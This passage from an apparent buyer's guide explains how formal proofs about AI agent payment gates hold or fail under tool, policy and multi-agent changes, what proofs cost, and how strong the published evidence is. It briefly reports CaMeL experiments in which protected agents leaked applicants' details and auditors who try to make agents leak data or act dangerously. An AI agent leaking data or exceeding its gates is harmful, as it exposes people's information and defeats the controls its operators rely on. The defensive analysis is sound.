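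The researchers created the wrong answers mechanically, for example by removing a condition from a correct one, and they note that real chatbots may make different mistakes. They also tested the service on an airline's refund policy. After a person spent several hours correcting the translation, wrong approvals fell from two to zero, and the share of correct answers the service approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. But only 18 of the test answers were wrong, so zero wrong approvals is still compatible with a true wrong-approval rate of about 15%.

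The AWS service could well be useful for checking a chatbot that answers customers' questions, since an answer it doesn't approve can be rewritten or sent to a person. But "99%" doesn't mean that it recognises 99% of correct answers, and AWS's promise of "provable assurance" applies only to the step after translation. A buyer should ask any vendor for the four counts behind a percentage: right approvals, wrong approvals, right refusals and wrong refusals.

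### What a change does to a proof

A proof about the gate covers particular versions of the code and the rules, so the company needs to know which changes leave the proof valid.

| Change | What happens to the proof about the gate | What someone has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the language model | It still holds | Retest how much work the agent completes, and retest any model that supplies facts |
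| A tool changes | It may describe a tool that no longer exists | Compare the new tool with the old description, then rerun the proof |
| The policy changes | It covers the old rules | Translate the changed clauses and recheck the whole set for conflicts |
| The company adds a second agent | It holds only if its assumptions do | Check what the second agent can change |

Tool changes are the easiest to miss because the company's own code stays the same. Suppose the gate's limit is 500,000 cents, and the bank has just changed its interface to take whole dollars instead of cents. The agent asks to pay 380,000 cents for a $3,800 invoice. The gate approves the request, as it was proved to do, and the bank pays $380,000. To guard against this, the gate could refuse to start when the bank's published description of its interface has changed, and the company could send a small test payment every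 morning.

When the policy changes, some of the old work can be reused. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) describes a service that lets customers save test questions with the expected answers and rerun them on the new policy. Dantas and colleagues point out that if engineers specify concerns such as data access and human approval separately, they can update one without verifying everything again, though this only works if the concerns don't depend on each other.

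### When two verified agents fail together

Two agents can each satisfy a proved limit and still spend too much together. Suppose an invoice agent and a travel-booking agent each have a limit of $25,000 a month, but the company's account holds only $40,000. Each gate enforces its own limit, but together they allow the agents to try to spend $50,000. The company can fix this by giving both gates one shared total, or by choosing limits that add up to no more than $40,000.

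A subtler failure occurs when a proof's assumption stops being true. The invoice gate pays only accounts marked "confirmed", and its proof assumes that only employees can set that mark. Later the company adds an agent that registers new suppliers. This agent's gate provably sets the mark only after the supplier has replied to an email. A fraudster registers as a supplier, replies to the email and sends an invoice, which a busy manager approves. Both gates work as proved, but the company pays the fraudster because employees are no longer the only ones who can set the mark.

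A solver could have found this problem in advance. Let A be everything the invoice proof relies on, including its own invariant. The company has to show that

for every state s and every call b that the supplier gate allows: if A(s) holds, then A(s after b) holds

If the supplier agent can set the mark without an employee, that is a counterexample to what the invoice agent's proof assumes. The company also has to check whether the invoice agent can break anything the supplier agent's proof relies on. Checking each of ten agents against the other nine takes 90 checks, so it is often simpler to route every action that touches the bank account through one gate.

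There is little research on such failures in AI agents. Dantas and colleagues compared the coverage of seven verification and enforcement systems, and none had a full evaluation of multi-agent safety. But such failures did occur in the CaMeL experiments described earlier, in which three protected agents together leaked applicants' details.

### What a proof costs

Proof used to take an enormous amount of work. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes seL4, in 2009, as the first general-purpose operating-system kernel with a proof that its code did everything its specification required. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, for a kernel of roughly 10,000 lines of C. Its developers estimated that the proof took about 20 person-years, roughly half of which went into reusable tools and libraries.

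*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes the verification of xv6, a small kernel that universities use for teaching, with extensive help from AI agents. The kernel's 6,657 lines of code needed about 1.6 million lines of proof, or 240 per line. It is hard to imagine people writing that much proof by hand for a teaching kernel. The team also found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the mathematical model of the processor, which was part of the trusted base.

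AI has clearly made proofs much cheaper to write, but it's hard to say by how much. The xv6 proof goes down to the hardware, so the two projects did different work, and counting lines of proof doesn't show how many hours or how much money either one took. Vendors don't help much either. Galois promises in *AI + formal methods* that AI makes formal methods "dramatically faster, cheaper", but gives no figures.

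The people on the xv6 project still laid out the overall plan in detail and were heavily involved in designing the specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the resulting paper. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) also reports that, in a project where agents wrote verified security software, the main bottleneck became writing the right specification and comparing it with the published standard. In one case the specification didn't match the standard, so the proved code was wrong.

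Specifications written by people have errors too. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (2026) studied how open-source projects use bounded model checking, which searches a program's behaviour up to a fixed number of steps. Across ten projects, it found specification errors in 35 of the small programs that set up these searches. Automatically translated specifications still need human review. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) warns against using its system's output in safety-critical applications unless a qualified expert has reviewed it, even when it has passed the system's own checks.

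Speeding up the proof saves only part of the total time, because the specification still has to be written. Suppose a project needs 20 days for the specification and 80 for the proof. If AI cuts the proof to 2 days, the proof is done 40 times faster, but the project still takes 22 days.

Now that proofs are quicker to produce, a buyer can also infer less from one. When a proof took years, its existence suggested that experts had thought hard about what to prove. An agent can now prove a badly chosen property over a weekend, so the fourth question, about who checked the specification, matters more.

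### How strong the published evidence is

A vendor may cite published research to support its claim. Dantas and colleagues graded the nine main claims in the 38 studies they reviewed, using a version of GRADE, a scale from medical research. They started each claim at "High" and lowered it one level for each kind of weakness: limited methods, conflicting results, unrealistic tests, or too little data. Seven of the nine claims ended at "Very Low", the bottom of the scale, which means the true figures are likely to differ substantially from the published ones.

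The seven claims include the claim that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance in closed domains, which is based on two studies, and the verifier-tax result, which is based on one. The other two claims were rated "Moderate", but neither shows that verification makes agents safer. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark, and the other is that language models write grammatically valid temporal logic more than 90% of the time.

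The grades may even be too high, because GRADE normally starts observational studies at "Low". But they leave out later experiments, because the main search ended in May 2026. A grade of "Very Low" means that nobody has tested the methods enough, not that they fail.

The grades apply to experimental results, not to a proof about a particular gate. The proof that S + R ≤ L doesn't need to be repeated on a second benchmark. But if a vendor claims that an agent behind its gate still completes 90% of its work, that claim rests on an experiment, and the buyer should ask for what Dantas and colleagues say would raise a grade: published test code, the exact model version, repeated runs with confidence intervals, realistic tools, and results from an independent laboratory.

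### What to require where proof cannot reach

Even a buyer who gets good answers to all seven questions still faces risks, such as a forged delivery record or an approved purchase that nobody needed. The contract should deal with these in other ways.

Caps limit the loss from mistakes that nobody predicted. If the agent can spend at most $2,000 a day and someone reviews the payments every seven days, it can lose at most $14,000 between reviews. A daily cap is therefore worth having even when a monthly cap has already been proved.

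Delays make some mistakes reversible. The company could hold every first payment to a new account for two days, which would give the real supplier time to object to a change of bank details. A delay helps only if someone reviews the payment before the hold ends, so a two-day hold with a weekly review will miss most problems.

Human approval needs testing like any other component. The company can mix fake bad requests into the queue, with a safeguard that stops them from reaching the bank. If reviewers reject all 60 fakes, the 3/n rule puts their miss rate below about 5%, at least for mistakes like those. If they approve 20, the approval step provides little protection. Reviewers should also see the evidence, not just the agent's summary, because the agent may have misread the invoice.

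Independent testers should write their own rules, choose their own attacks and repeat the tests after each model update. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) profiles the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines this kind of testing with insurance. Its auditors try to make an agent leak data, invent facts or act dangerously, and the price of cover depends on how safe the agent proves to be. The company's standard, AIUC-1, has the same purpose as crash tests for cars but is based on much less accident data.

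Before paying for insurance, the buyer should check that the policy also covers cases where the gate worked as proved but the money went to the wrong person.
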